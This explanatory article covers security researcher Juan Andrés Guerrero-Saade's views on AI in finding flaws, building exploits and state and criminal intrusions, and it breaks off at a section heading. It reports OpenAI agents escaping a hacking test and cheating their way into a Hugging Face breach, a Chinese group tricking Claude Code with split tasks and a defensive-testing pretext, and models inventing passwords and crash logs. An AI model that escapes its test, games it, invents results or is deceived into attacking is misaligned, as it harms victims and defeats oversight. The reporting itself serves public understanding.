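# Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade on AI in offensive cyber operations and vulnerability discovery

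## Who is Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, and where has he stated his views on AI and hacking?

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade (JAGS) is a malware researcher at the American security company SentinelOne and one of three hosts of *Three Buddy Problem*, a weekly podcast on state hacking and computer security. Malware is software that spies on, damages or takes over machines against their owners' wishes. He has spoken publicly about language models and security work since at least March 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 the subject came up in almost every episode of the podcast. He has opinions on three questions that divide security researchers: whether AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the attacks that follow, whether governments or criminals gain more from it, and whether attackers or defenders will come out ahead. He has long experience of reading attackers' code, and he works for a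 company that sells security products.

### Career and position

Guerrero-Saade's background is in research on philosophical logic and the philosophy of AI, according to the training company Ringzer0's *Advisory Board // Juan Andres Guerro-Sade*. He advised the government of Ecuador on cybersecurity and national security, and worked on targeted attacks at GReAT, the research team of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. In *Exploding beepers, critical CUPS flaws, Windows Recall rebuilt for security* (2024), episode 14 of the podcast he now co-hosts with Costin Raiu, he recalled that when they first met he could not do any reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. He learned it over the following decade. After Kaspersky, he worked at Chronicle, Google's security business, as "Research Tsar", and co-founded a start-up, Stairwell.

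He led SentinelLabs, the research arm of SentinelOne, and his titles at the company help to date his statements. *Mr Juan Andres Guerrero Saade*, an October 2022 speaker page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, lists him as senior director of SentinelLabs. He was executive director for intelligence and security research in 2025, according to LABScon, and vice-president for the same field in June 2026. His title changed again that summer, and SentinelLabs' *Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade* and LABScon's *Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade* now list him as Distinguished Fellow and adviser to SentinelOne's executive leadership team. He is also a resident fellow for threat intelligence at the Alperovitch Institute, the cybersecurity centre of Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), where he has taught as an adjunct professor.

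Most of his research concerns hacking groups that work for governments, which the industry often calls "advanced persistent threats" (APTs). In February 2022 he published an early analysis of HermeticWiper, which erased Windows machines in Ukrainian organisations, and a month later he and his colleagues described AcidRain, which wiped modems. His research that September covered Metador, a group of unknown origin found inside telecoms companies, internet providers and universities. He also studies code that is years or decades old, and the podcast's hosts describe him and Raiu as "malware paleontologists". His joint study of Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against American government networks in the late 1990s, is in the permanent exhibition of the International Spy Museum in Washington. More recently, SentinelLabs documented fast16, sabotage malware from 2005. Brownie2019 relayed in *Nuclear-Sabotage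 Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* that it interfered with engineering software.

Guerrero-Saade takes apart attackers' programs after the fact, so he can judge first-hand how much a language model helps with reverse engineering. He has less authority on finding new flaws and turning them into working attacks, a related specialty for which the podcast tends to bring in guests who do it for a living.

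He founded LABScon, a conference for threat-intelligence researchers, who track hacking groups and publish on them. Its third edition, in 2024, drew 164 people from 16 countries. His keynote there criticized his own industry. On the podcast a few days later, he said researchers had lost influence to executives, investors and large technology companies, and he named Cisco and Microsoft among those moving "in a bad direction". He added that his own position was privileged because SentinelOne had given his team money and had laid nobody off.

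SentinelOne has a commercial interest in what Guerrero-Saade says about AI. Lawfare's *Brandon Wales*, a profile of one of the company's vice-presidents, calls it a "leading AI-powered cybersecurity firm", and engineers such as the one in SentinelLabs' *Edir Garcia Lazo* build AI agents for security tasks. These agents are language models that run tools and act over many steps towards a goal. The company benefits when customers believe that AI makes attackers faster and is also the remedy, and Guerrero-Saade's public optimism suits that pitch. *AI Has Changed The Speed And Scale Of Cyberattacks* (Witts, 2026) reports that he called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity to redefine the security space" in a talk at the Infosecurity Europe trade fair in London. His advice in the same talk is harder to explain by commercial interest. He told security chiefs to give their own experts AI budgets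 rather than wait for vendors to add AI features to existing products, which is what much of his industry sells. He also warned that the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, would otherwise push whatever was convenient for them to sell. He made a similar criticism of different targets in his 2024 keynote, which suggests that his conviction is older than the AI boom.

### The podcast as a source

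Guerrero-Saade talks most on the podcast Three Buddy Problem, which he hosts with Ryan Naraine, a journalist, and Raiu, a Romanian malware researcher. Episode 12 appeared in September 2024 and episode 120 in November 2026, and a regular episode now lasts two or three hours. The threat-intelligence company TLPBLACK sponsors the show, and one November 2026 episode opened with a segment on TLPBLACK and AI agents that watch edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access machines at the border of a network. The conversation is still useful, because the hosts swear, contradict each other and change their minds, and a researcher thinking aloud for three hours reveals more than a press release does. But written records of the show need to be read with care.

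The show notes briefly summarize the panel's discussions, and most don't attribute views to individual speakers. An August 2025 note says the hosts "tackle" Google's Big Sleep project and the "automation hype" around the company XBOW, both of which use AI to find flaws, but it doesn't identify who thought it was hype. The notes of 2 October 2026 also don't identify who accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" over GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines). Notes from later that month describe defenders running into guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit certain requests, while GLM-5.3 did the work without refusing. Guerrero-Saade took part in both conversations and may well have held both views, but his participation doesn't prove that he did.

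Guest episodes carry a further risk of attributing other people's views to Guerrero-Saade. In October 2026 the show recorded a run of interviews at Offensive AI Con, a conference in California, and the striking claims in those episode notes are the guests'. For example, Aaron Grattafiori of the start-up Umbriel AI explains why a surge in newly found flaws has not yet led to a surge in attacks. The notes only occasionally single out Guerrero-Saade. According to Three Buddy Problem's summary of episode 92, "Juanito" (his nickname) argued for operating systems that are written by an AI and refuse all outside code.

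Transcripts are better evidence because they label each speaker, but they are raw output from speech-recognition software. In Three Buddy Problem's *Episodes Tagged with "Chatgpt"* (2024), a feed of show notes, the link to one transcript carries the warning "unedited, AI-generated". The transcript of episode 47, *Russia hacks Ukraine war supply lines, Signal blocks Windows screenshots* (2025), renders the show's name as "the Three-Body Problem", ChatGPT as "ChurchGPT" and Raiu as "c". Most such errors are harmless, but one in the same episode reverses a meaning. Guerrero-Saade appears to call the United States "most efficient" at running elections, and the text makes clear that the word was "deficient" only because Naraine asked him to repeat himself. Speakers usually are not asked to do that, so a single word in a transcript is weak evidence. An argument that he develops over several sentences,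 with reasons and an example, will usually still be clear despite transcription errors.

In episode 47, the hosts discussed a report by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies abroad. The report came with faulty YARA rules, which are short search patterns that analysts use to recognise malware. Naraine asked whether AI should just write such rules. Guerrero-Saade, who was trying OpenAI's o3 model on the problem as they spoke, thought this was "absolutely doable", though only within limits and as part of a more complex system. He thought automation would let a team produce many more rules, but somebody with Raiu's experience would still have to read each one and judge whether it was good. He said older rule generators already did about 60 percent of the job. He thought the agencies' problem was probably that nobody had asked their own experts, who could have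 caught the errors.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

It is vague to say that AI "helps hackers" without saying which part of their work it helps with. Suppose a garden furniture maker runs a file-transfer server so that suppliers can send it drawings over the internet, and a group of hackers wants the company's customer records.

The group begins by trying to discover a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to make software or hardware do what its owner does not want. It gets a copy of the server software and tries fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. One very long file name crashes the program. A crash is only a hint, so someone reverse-engineers that part of the program and finds that it copies the name into a space in memory that is too small, and the surplus overwrites whatever is next to it. The maker doesn't know about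 this vulnerability and has no fix, which makes it a zero-day.

Next the hackers need an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the vulnerability. They must shape the file name so that the spilled bytes make the server run their instructions rather than just crash, despite defences such as the random placement of programs in memory. Even then they control only a restricted account. A second exploit, against the operating system, gives them full control of the machine. Several exploits that get past successive layers of protection form an exploit chain.

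The group can now get in quickly. It sends the file to the furniture firm's server, takes over the server and installs a program that will let it back in later. The customer records are on another machine, so the intruders move through the network, trying to look like ordinary employees. They look for stored passwords, log in to an office computer, learn which staff can reach the customer database and use one of their accounts. Then they copy the records and send them out in portions small enough to escape notice.

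Another group could reach the same server with less effort by waiting. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The flaw is now an n-day, which means it is public and has a fix, but remains open on every machine that hasn't been updated. The patch window is the time between the release of the fix and the first attacks on machines without it, and defenders have that long to update safely.

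Scarce skill is needed mainly in the first two steps, and mainly when the target is well defended. Many people can crash a neglected file server, but very few can break into a current iPhone. That is why an iPhone exploit chain can be worth $50 million, the figure given in the podcast's notes for 13 November 2026 for one that the research firm Calif refuses to sell. A week earlier, the notes for an episode on OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber put the cost of 948 Linux exploits at $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 each. The first figure is a market value and the second a production cost, so they aren't directly comparable, but together they show how much depends on the target and on whether people or AI do the work.

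Moving through a network takes a different skill. Each action is fairly ordinary, but it is hard to string many together without a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute built a 32-step practice attack on a corporate network for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and it requires several kinds of skill. Staying unnoticed is hard enough that Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives evasion its own category, alongside network attack and finding and exploiting flaws. Copying the files at the end is easy by comparison, though a spy service also has to know which ones are worth reading.

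Hackers can also skip the first two steps by telephoning the furniture firm's help desk, posing as an employee who has lost a phone and asking for a new login. Stuart McKenzie of the incident-response company Mandiant told the same London trade fair that such calls were rising sharply, and an analyst at McDonald's said there that three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. AI helped with this kind of deception early on. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) examined each phase of an attack and drew on an experiment from June 2023, in which people with varying hacking experience played war games using either ChatGPT or ordinary search engines. It identified social engineering, the manipulation of people, as the phase where beginners and experts alike stood to benefit most clearly. The models of 2023 are long obsolete, but the finding still shows why it is a mistake, and a common one, to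 assume that an intrusion costs as much as an exploit.

### Where he stood in 2024

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people were predicting a wave of machine-made malware. CyberScoop's *Reality check* countered that the chatbot was no expert at writing malware and that good code still took a great deal of expertise. Guerrero-Saade was interested instead in how language models could help malware analysts and the people who train analysts, the subject of DEATH Labs' podcast episode *Can ChatGPT Help Malware Analysts?*, on which he was the guest in March 2023.

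Episode 12 of his own show, *Security use-cases for AI chain-of-thought reasoning* (2024), dated 14 September, was about o1, a new OpenAI model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro stood in for Raiu, who was on holiday. Bernadett-Shapiro had helped start OpenAI's first programme for testing its models' cybersecurity capabilities, and SentinelOne's *Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro* now lists him as one of the company's AI research scientists. The three discussed the hype around o1, its possible uses in security, chatbots and privacy, and the debate over open and closed models. The show notes attribute no opinion on any of these to Guerrero-Saade.

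In July 2026 he and Bernadett-Shapiro published a SentinelLabs study of how well AI models analyse malware. According to the team's own account, relayed in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, its analysts had been hopeful about language models since late 2022. The early models were good for teaching but too crude for real casework. The first to keep at a problem the way reverse engineering demands was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Within months the researcher Sean Heelan had used o3 to find an unknown flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

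SentinelLabs wrote this account in hindsight, when by 2026 it had good reason to remember having been early, and the account gives the team's view rather than Guerrero-Saade's alone. Still, it agrees with his recorded remarks. In 2025 he wanted an expert to check every rule that a model wrote. In London in June 2026, after the models had improved enormously, he said that AI tools could do in hours a job that had once taken the best reverse engineer he knew several weeks, but he still wanted an expert to supervise the work. SentinelLabs also complained that the AI labs had chosen to pursue vulnerability discovery, and that the security world's understanding of what the models could do had hardly got beyond it.

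## Does he think AI speeds up finding and exploiting software flaws?

Judging by his recorded remarks, Guerrero-Saade thinks AI speeds up technical security work if somebody can check its output. He has said much less about whether a model can turn a flaw into a reliable exploit. His guests have said a good deal about that, and some are more sceptical than the companies that build the models.

### From Big Sleep to GPT-6 Cyber

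Episode 57, from the Black Hat conference in August 2025, covered two early successes. Google's Big Sleep is a language model with the tools of a human bug hunter. It reads source code, identifies possible flaws, and runs the program on test inputs to check them. Google announced in November 2024 that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a database inside most phones and browsers. In August 2025 the company reported a first batch of 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software.

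XBOW's agent tests a running website from the outside, sending requests and looking for a response that proves a flaw. In mid-2025 it reached the top of the American ranking on HackerOne, a marketplace where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Three Buddy Problem's *Live from Black Hat* (2025) links to XBOW's own account of the climb and to an article on whether the "AI hacker" deserved the hype. HackerOne gives points for accepted reports, which favours anyone who can submit many of them, and software can keep looking for small flaws long after a person would get bored. The ranking was therefore good evidence that AI could find ordinary flaws quickly, but weak evidence about hard ones. The hosts returned to the promise and hype of AI security a week later in Three Buddy Problem's *On AI's future, security's failures, and what comes next…* (2025), but neither episode's notes give Guerrero-Saade's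 own verdict.

He was more forthcoming that October, in episode 67 of Three Buddy Problem, *Apple Exploit-Chain Bounties, Wireless Proximity Exploits and Tactical Suitcases*. He had just been to the first Offensive AI Con, run by the start-up Dreadnode, and liked that speakers talked about which methods had worked and which had failed. People there wanted to automate vulnerability discovery and red teaming, in which a company hires people to attack it. He thought the difficulty was "how do you effectively verify that the thing did what you said it did". An agent might report that it has taken passwords from the server that controls a company's accounts. If a program can confirm that without human help, a researcher can run the agent a thousand times and find out which model does the job best.

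Guerrero-Saade came closest to changing his mind in the same conversation. He said that his colleague Bernadett-Shapiro had called him a "maximalist", someone who chooses the heaviest and most expensive model. Dreadnode had shown a small model of about eight billion parameters, tuned for the task, beating a much larger one, apparently OpenAI's o1 pro. His "real takeaway" was that, for certain problems, a cheap open model with the right tuning will outperform a slow and costly one from a frontier lab. Using invented prices, he said a reverse-engineering job might cost $2 a run on GPT-5 Pro and "0.02 cents" on the Chinese model Kimi K2. At those prices, the hundred million runs he had in mind would cost $200 million on GPT-5 Pro and $20,000 on Kimi K2, or $2 million on Kimi K2 if he meant two cents.

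He had reasons to favor Dreadnode, since its founders are his friends and the company had sponsored LABScon for three years. Naraine told him he sounded like a pitchman and objected that paying a company to test the models just adds another bill. Guerrero-Saade answered that anyone whose product depends on a model has to pay for that testing, because the lab can change the model overnight without telling customers. He said Anthropic had done this to him.

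Three weeks later, Dave Aitel of OpenAI came on the show to discuss Aardvark, which the hosts had first talked about in May in Three Buddy Problem's *Signalgate redux, OpenAI's Aardvark, normalizing cyber offense* (2025). Aardvark reads a project's code, looks for flaws, tries to trigger them to confirm they are real, and proposes fixes. In Three Buddy Problem's *OpenAI's Dave Aitel talks Aardvark, economics of bug-hunting with LLMs* (2025), the hosts pressed Aitel on where such models beat fuzzers. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes. If a program sends a file without first requiring a password, nothing crashes, but someone reading the code may well see the mistake. OpenAI's Matt Knight later credited Aardvark with finding a significant bug in OpenSSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers, according to the podcast summary *The AI That Found A Bug In The World's Most Audited Code*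 (2025).

Sean Heelan's Linux discovery in the spring of 2025 shows how fast this moved. Heelan was testing o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand when the model found a different one. He concluded in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that models made experts far more efficient but were not about to replace them. He thought o3 had a reasonable chance with problems that fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, so an expert still had to choose which code to give o3.

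Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company withheld the model from general release. In Three Buddy Problem's *The Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing Shockwave* (2026), the panel asked whether the model was a step change, and Raiu considered whether the whole thing was a publicity stunt. Bruce Dang of the research firm Calif has since given Anthropic some outside support. On the show in November, he discussed March 2026 as the moment when Mythos started finding real bugs.

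By the time the hosts discussed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on 8 November 2026, few people could still doubt that AI finds software flaws. In October, an AI-assisted discovery in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, had led governments to take websites offline. The argument about GPT-6 Cyber was over the cost of turning flaws into exploits, 948 of them in this case.

In these episodes, Guerrero-Saade never reverses his view that AI helps, but the jobs he would give it grew. In 2025 he wanted a model to draft search patterns for an expert to check, and by April 2026 he was arguing for entire operating systems written by AI. Better models are probably the main reason. He still reports their failures. An August 2026 episode of Three Buddy Problem covered his unpublished test of Claude Opus 5, which slowly reached 25 percent and got stuck.

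### From a flaw to a reliable exploit

A flaw report only has to convince an engineer that something is wrong, while an exploit has to work on somebody else's machine, often on several versions of the software, without causing a crash that alerts the owner. A success rate of one in five is impressive in a research demonstration but too low for a spy service that gets a single attempt at a diplomat's phone.

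Mark Dowd co-founded Azimuth, which did offensive research, and now directs Vigilant Labs. He came on the Three Buddy Problem podcast two weeks after its Mythos episode. *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026) summarizes his position as being that "Mark Dowd in a box" isn't quite the threat that the hype suggests. He and the hosts discussed finding bugs and implementing exploits as separate skills, and whether AI would make low-end exploits cheaper without affecting the high end of the market. Dowd has an interest in the answer because he sells high-end exploit skills, but he also has firsthand experience of using AI in his work.

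Anthropic's report is the best evidence against him. Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped two sandboxes, the restricted areas meant to contain a program that goes wrong. It also took full control of a FreeBSD server over the network without needing to log in. Anthropic added that people without expertise could use the model to find and exploit sophisticated flaws. The two exploits are complete attacks on serious software, and they rule out any general claim that models find bugs but can't use them. However, Anthropic chose which examples to publish, and they don't give the failure rate.

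The researcher Matt Suiche documents a failure in more detail in *Calif MIE, Part I*. He set the Chinese model Kimi K3 to work for five days on an Apple kernel running in a virtual machine. He made none of the technical choices and acted more like a reviewer, telling the model when it had reached a dead end or needed to think harder. K3 proved every component the challenge graded, one of them in three independent ways, but it did not get root, which is full control of the machine. Having all the parts of an exploit is far from having a working one, because each part has to leave the system in the right state for the next.

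Federico Kirschbaum, who heads XBOW's Security Lab, told the hosts about a race between a skilled human and a model. XBOW had a flaw in Exim, a program that runs mail servers, and the two competed to get past the random placement of programs in memory, a defence that stops an attacker from knowing where anything is. Three Buddy Problem's *Federico Kirschbaum on XBOW, AI Hackers, and the Future of Pen Testing* (2026) doesn't name a winner, but it describes Kirschbaum's "surreal" experience of watching the model reason its way to a bypass. That matters more than who finished first, because the bypass is one of the steps for which companies used to need a specialist. Still, this was one flaw in one program, and the story comes from a company that sells the model's services.

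Some of the gap between finding and exploiting flaws is artificial. Dowd's episode had a segment on guardrails and the "POC" wall. A POC, or proof of concept, is a small demonstration that a flaw is real, and a model that refuses to write one looks less capable than it is. An attacker with an unrestricted model wouldn't face those refusals, and by May 2026 the hosts were already discussing a zero-day that Google described as "AI-written".

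### What an exploit costs

GPT-6 Cyber's 948 Linux exploits cost $1.2 million, or about $1,266 each. In October, Valentina Palmiotti (chompie) of IBM's X-Force team described a much cheaper system. Her pipeline uses older Claude models to write Windows kernel exploits without supervision. According to Three Buddy Problem, it came "within a hair of Mythos" at about $180 per exploit chain.

The two prices cover different things, so they don't show that Palmiotti is seven times as efficient as OpenAI. Her pipeline starts from n-days, so the $180 excludes the cost of finding the flaws. It is unclear from the show's notes whether OpenAI's total includes that cost, or whether the 948 exploits use 948 different flaws. Windows and Linux also have different defences, and a chain may contain more than one exploit.

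Failed attempts can also raise the price a great deal. If a run costs $100 and one run in ten succeeds, each exploit costs $1,000 on average. A total divided by the number of successes probably includes the failed runs, but a price per chain may not. Neither figure clearly includes salaries, and Palmiotti's pipeline depends on her years of expertise in Windows exploitation.

Dustin Childs, who helps run the hacking contest Pwn2Own, said in AI Security Brief's *Can agentic AI really find zero-days?* (2026) that the Berlin event had paid nearly $1.3 million for 47 zero-days. That is a little under $28,000 each, though this is prize money, not the cost of the work. OpenAI got twenty times as many exploits for almost the same total. Even if its true cost per exploit were several times higher, a criminal group or a small government agency could afford it.

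Palmiotti's result also supports the lesson Guerrero-Saade drew from Dreadnode's talk a year earlier. She came close to matching the spring's most powerful model with older models by building a good system around them that checks its own work. He hadn't been talking about kernel exploits, and she may not have tuned the models, but the economics match his description. The hosts had been following the trend since at least January, when they discussed an essay by Heelan on low-cost exploit generation.

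### Compiled programs, false results and new techniques

In the Mythos episode, the panel discussed the difference between source code and compiled programs as the model's "real limits". Programmers write source code with meaningful names and often comments. Compiling it produces instructions for the processor and discards most of what helps a reader. Several of Anthropic's best examples come from OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, whose source code is public, while Microsoft and Apple keep much of theirs private.

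That limit has weakened. In Elastic's *Patch diff to SYSTEM*, a researcher used language models to compare Windows before and after a January 2026 update and built a reliable exploit that gives an ordinary account full control. He noted that Palmiotti and a colleague had shown this was possible nearly three years earlier, but that they were among the best in the world, while he was one of "us mere mortals". In May, Aaron Portnoy of the AI security company Mindgard told the show about using a model on 800,000 decompiled functions, the approximate source code that a tool reconstructs from a compiled program. By October, Aaron Grattafiori thought closed-source programs and device firmware were within reach too. However, Elastic's researcher and Palmiotti both worked on flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, and a compiled program is much easier to understand when an update shows which part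 to examine.

The objection about verification has held up better. Dang told the hosts that verification was now the real bottleneck, and he had seen crash logs that a model had made up. False crash logs are especially troublesome because a reviewer would normally ask for the log as proof. Dang accepts that the models find real bugs, and his main complaint is close to the one Guerrero-Saade made in October 2025, so he is less of an opponent than he might seem.

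Palmiotti has had better results. She told AI Security Brief that she had let a model check its own finds and asked to see "the bugs that you were able to prove are real". It returned a few, which won her over. Her experience is consistent with Dang's if the proof comes from outside the model, because a model can make up a crash report more easily than it can fake a crash on a machine that a separate program is monitoring. Perri Adams, who created DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, made the related argument that verifiers are the key to getting useful work out of AI, in an interview listed in Three Buddy Problem's notes for May 2026. Easy verification also helps explain why the models improved so quickly at hacking. An exploit either gives control of the machine or it doesn't, so a lab can let a model try thousands of times and keep what works. It is much harder to score whether an analyst has correctly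 identified the government behind an attack.

Even a good checker can't help if the model never comes up with the right idea. Palmiotti's episode included a segment on models knowing only public techniques, and another on a Pwn2Own bug that Claude had called unexploitable. Professional exploit writers keep their best methods secret, so those methods are missing from the labs' training data. Palmiotti tests models on bugs she hasn't published, a sensible precaution since a model may have read about any public one. More broadly, Portnoy expects language models to "take out the trash", meaning the easy bugs, but not to come up with something like speculative-execution attacks, which steal data by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time based on guesses.

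Dowd may be right to doubt that AI can invent new techniques, but that limit would protect fewer people than it seems. A flaw that everyone has missed for 27 years can still be of a known kind. Most organisations run software with plenty of those flaws, and attackers don't need a new technique when a known one works. Secret methods matter most against recent phones and other targets whose makers have spent heavily on security. Dang's episode, recorded a week after the one on GPT-6 Cyber, still had a segment on why iPhones are hard to hack. Dowd's scepticism therefore holds up reasonably well for the products he sells, but much less well for a Linux server.

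### Is vulnerability research "cooked"?

The hosts debated whether AI would leave bug hunting "cooked", slang for finished, as a human profession in episode 92, on 3 April 2026, a week before they discussed Mythos Preview. Three Buddy Problem's 2026 episode list records the debate and puts the phrase next to the names of Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, and the security veteran Thomas Ptacek, but it includes no answer from Guerrero-Saade.

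In the same episode, the discussion of his AI-written operating systems turned to "killing dependencies", the outside components that most programs rely on and whose flaws they inherit. His proposal would leave researchers far less shared software to search, and a flaw in one component would no longer expose millions of machines. That would change the profession more than faster bug finding does. But the proposal depends on AI writing safer code than people do, and in an interview that October, Grattafiori and the hosts were still discussing whether models reintroduce bugs and whether flawless code is possible.

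The work left for people looks more like what Palmiotti or Suiche does, which is building the system, choosing the target, and redirecting a model when its approach is unproductive. Those jobs need fewer people than bug hunting used to, and it is unclear how beginners will learn them if models do all the easy exercises. In November the hosts gave researchers mourning "the old game" a talk described in the hosts' notes as a "tough-love pep talk".

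## Who gains more from AI in intrusions, governments or criminals?

In the remarks recorded under his name, Guerrero-Saade does not say whether governments or criminals gain more. He was on the podcast when it discussed most of the big AI-assisted intrusions of 2025 and 2026, but most of the recorded interpretations are attributed to the panel as a whole. The hosts are quick to mock the AI companies' publicity, and in the summer of 2026 they were sceptical that an AI could run an attack quietly. The cases suggest that criminals gain more than governments, because criminals can profit from fast, noisy attacks on many victims, while spies usually need to stay unnoticed inside a few.

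### Speed and stealth

Episode 105, in July 2026, had a segment on "flash attacks" versus "going low and slow" and covered an extreme case of each. The fast attack was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The company said an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end", according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The episode's slow case was Daxin, a backdoor that had resurfaced in Taiwan after 13 years of dwell time (the time intruders spend in a network before anyone finds them).

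The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. They had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were trying to cheat on it. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Few human teams could keep up that pace around the clock, and every action can leave a trace. Three Buddy Problem's *Hugging Face Just Got Hit by the First Fully Autonomous AI Attack* (2026) mentions 17,000 alerts before anyone caught the intruder. That number is so close to Dubach's that it may be a count of actions rather than alerts, but either way defenders had many chances to notice the intrusion.

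Two weeks earlier, in episode 104, the Three Buddy Problem hosts had asked whether AI can actually run an attack. The heading in the show notes gives the answer as "Spoiler: 14 detections", but doesn't identify the attack or the product that caught it. A ransomware crew can still succeed despite fourteen detections if nobody at the victim reads the alerts until morning, when the files are already encrypted. A spy service may be unable to tolerate even one detection, because defenders can use the tool's characteristics to search for it everywhere else the service has used it.

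An AI can also go unnoticed without being stealthy. In October, Katie Moussouris of the security firm Luta Security talked to Guerrero-Saade and Naraine about an OpenAI model that had ended up in Australian government systems. Nobody noticed for 52 days, according to Three Buddy Problem, and the episode's title attributes this to a "monitoring gap". The case is weak evidence of how well a model can hide from people who are looking for it.

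Attackers who move fast enough can succeed without hiding. Michael Coates said in testimony relayed by SANS, a security training organisation, that defenders often now respond to "attacks that are already in progress". SANS also cites MIT research in which autonomous agents gained higher privileges and chained exploits in seconds to minutes. If a company needs an hour to read an alert and disconnect a machine, an attack that takes twenty minutes can finish even if it triggers alerts immediately. That speed is useful for extortion and sabotage, but it doesn't help much with spying that has to go unnoticed for years, such as reading a foreign minister's email.

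### State hackers

The best-known case of a government using an AI agent became public in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes 80 to 90 percent of the work to the model, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The operators broke the campaign into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also exaggerated, at times reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

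The panel reacted sourly to Anthropic's report. Three Buddy Problem's *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak, Chinese buses* (2025) refers to the company's "conflicting self-promotion", though the hosts also discussed the future of automated state attacks. Anthropic was reporting the misuse of its product and advertising the product's power in the same document. That motive doesn't make the account false, and a pure advertisement would have left out the unflattering admission that Claude invented results.

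In September 2026, discussing another Anthropic threat report in episode 113, the hosts asked why anyone runs these attacks on Claude at all. A group that does so gives an American company a record of its targets and methods, which is strange for a Chinese spy service. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. If the more careful groups have already switched to such models, the cases that AI companies publish come disproportionately from the careless ones, and the public record understates what states do with AI.

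States also use models to write their tools. In January 2026 the panel discussed VoidLink, a China-linked malware framework "created entirely by AI", and what Three Buddy Problem's *Cheap, AI-generated zero-days and the real meaning of ‘advanced’ malware* calls the "collapsing line" between elite state operations and everyday attackers. For most of Guerrero-Saade's career, well-built custom malware suggested that a government was behind an attack, because few others could pay for it. If one developer with a model can produce a comparable framework, such malware is much weaker evidence of a government's involvement. The state saves some money, but criminals who could never have afforded such a tool gain a new ability.

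Lawfare, the national-security outlet, published the stronger argument that automation matters least in conflict between states. There are good reasons to think so. A government that wants one particular ministry's secrets can already pay people to work on it for a year, and its main worry is getting caught, so cheaper labour helps it little. It can also bribe an insider. When Joel Todoroff, a former American national security official, came on the show in October 2026, one segment was about "paying a sysadmin vs. burning tokens". A system administrator already has access to the whole network. A bribe may cost less than a long AI campaign against a well-defended target, and it does not use up a zero-day.

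Todoroff has a stake in the comparison because his start-up, Phyle, builds AI for reconnaissance and targeting, the work of deciding whom to attack and how. He was sceptical of the "AI 0-day factory". His business also suggests a limit to the Lawfare argument, because someone still has to sift through thousands of employees to find the administrator who has debts and the right passwords, and a language model does that tedious work well.

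Automation can also help attackers stay hidden. Michael Horka of Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, described to Naraine a system called Silent Train that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon uses. According to Three Buddy Problem, it links four to six hijacked home and small-office routers in about two minutes and wipes each one at the end of the day's session, so an investigator who traces the attack back finds a stranger's router with nothing on it. The notes do not attribute any of this to AI, but a state evidently finds the automation valuable, so the Lawfare argument is more convincing about breaking in than about covering tracks.

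### Government stocks of zero-days

Intelligence agencies save some zero-days for later use, and lose each one when someone else finds the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. So when the hosts of Three Buddy Problem discussed Mythos Preview in April 2026, the topics in the show's notes included why the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, "might not be thrilled about all this bug-fixing".

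Suppose an agency holds 40 working exploits, and outsiders find 5 percent of the underlying flaws each year. After three years, about 34 exploits would still work. If AI raised the yearly rate to 40 percent, fewer than nine would. These rates are invented, but fixes have accelerated, and Microsoft patched a record 622 flaws in its July 2026 update. Another reason to expect faster losses appears in the Three Buddy Problem podcast's notes on its interview with Federico Kirschbaum of XBOW, under the heading "An LLM-discovered bug is public by definition". If one team can find a flaw by asking a model, another team can ask the same model, so the flaw won't stay secret for long.

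Agencies can use the same models to replace exploits they lose, and a fix blocks an exploit only on machines where it is installed. The flaws most likely to survive need secret techniques, and only a few governments and their suppliers have many of those. AI therefore narrows the NSA's lead over smaller agencies, which can now afford exploits they couldn't before, but it probably doesn't yet threaten the most valuable exploits.

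Rich governments also have official powers that criminal gangs lack. They can decide who gets the strongest models. In June 2026 Washington suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks, and the hosts discussed what happens when "intelligence gets commoditized but access gets rationed". Governments can also authorize private companies to carry out offensive operations. In August the hosts discussed a White House memo that gives vetted companies this authority.

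### Organised criminals

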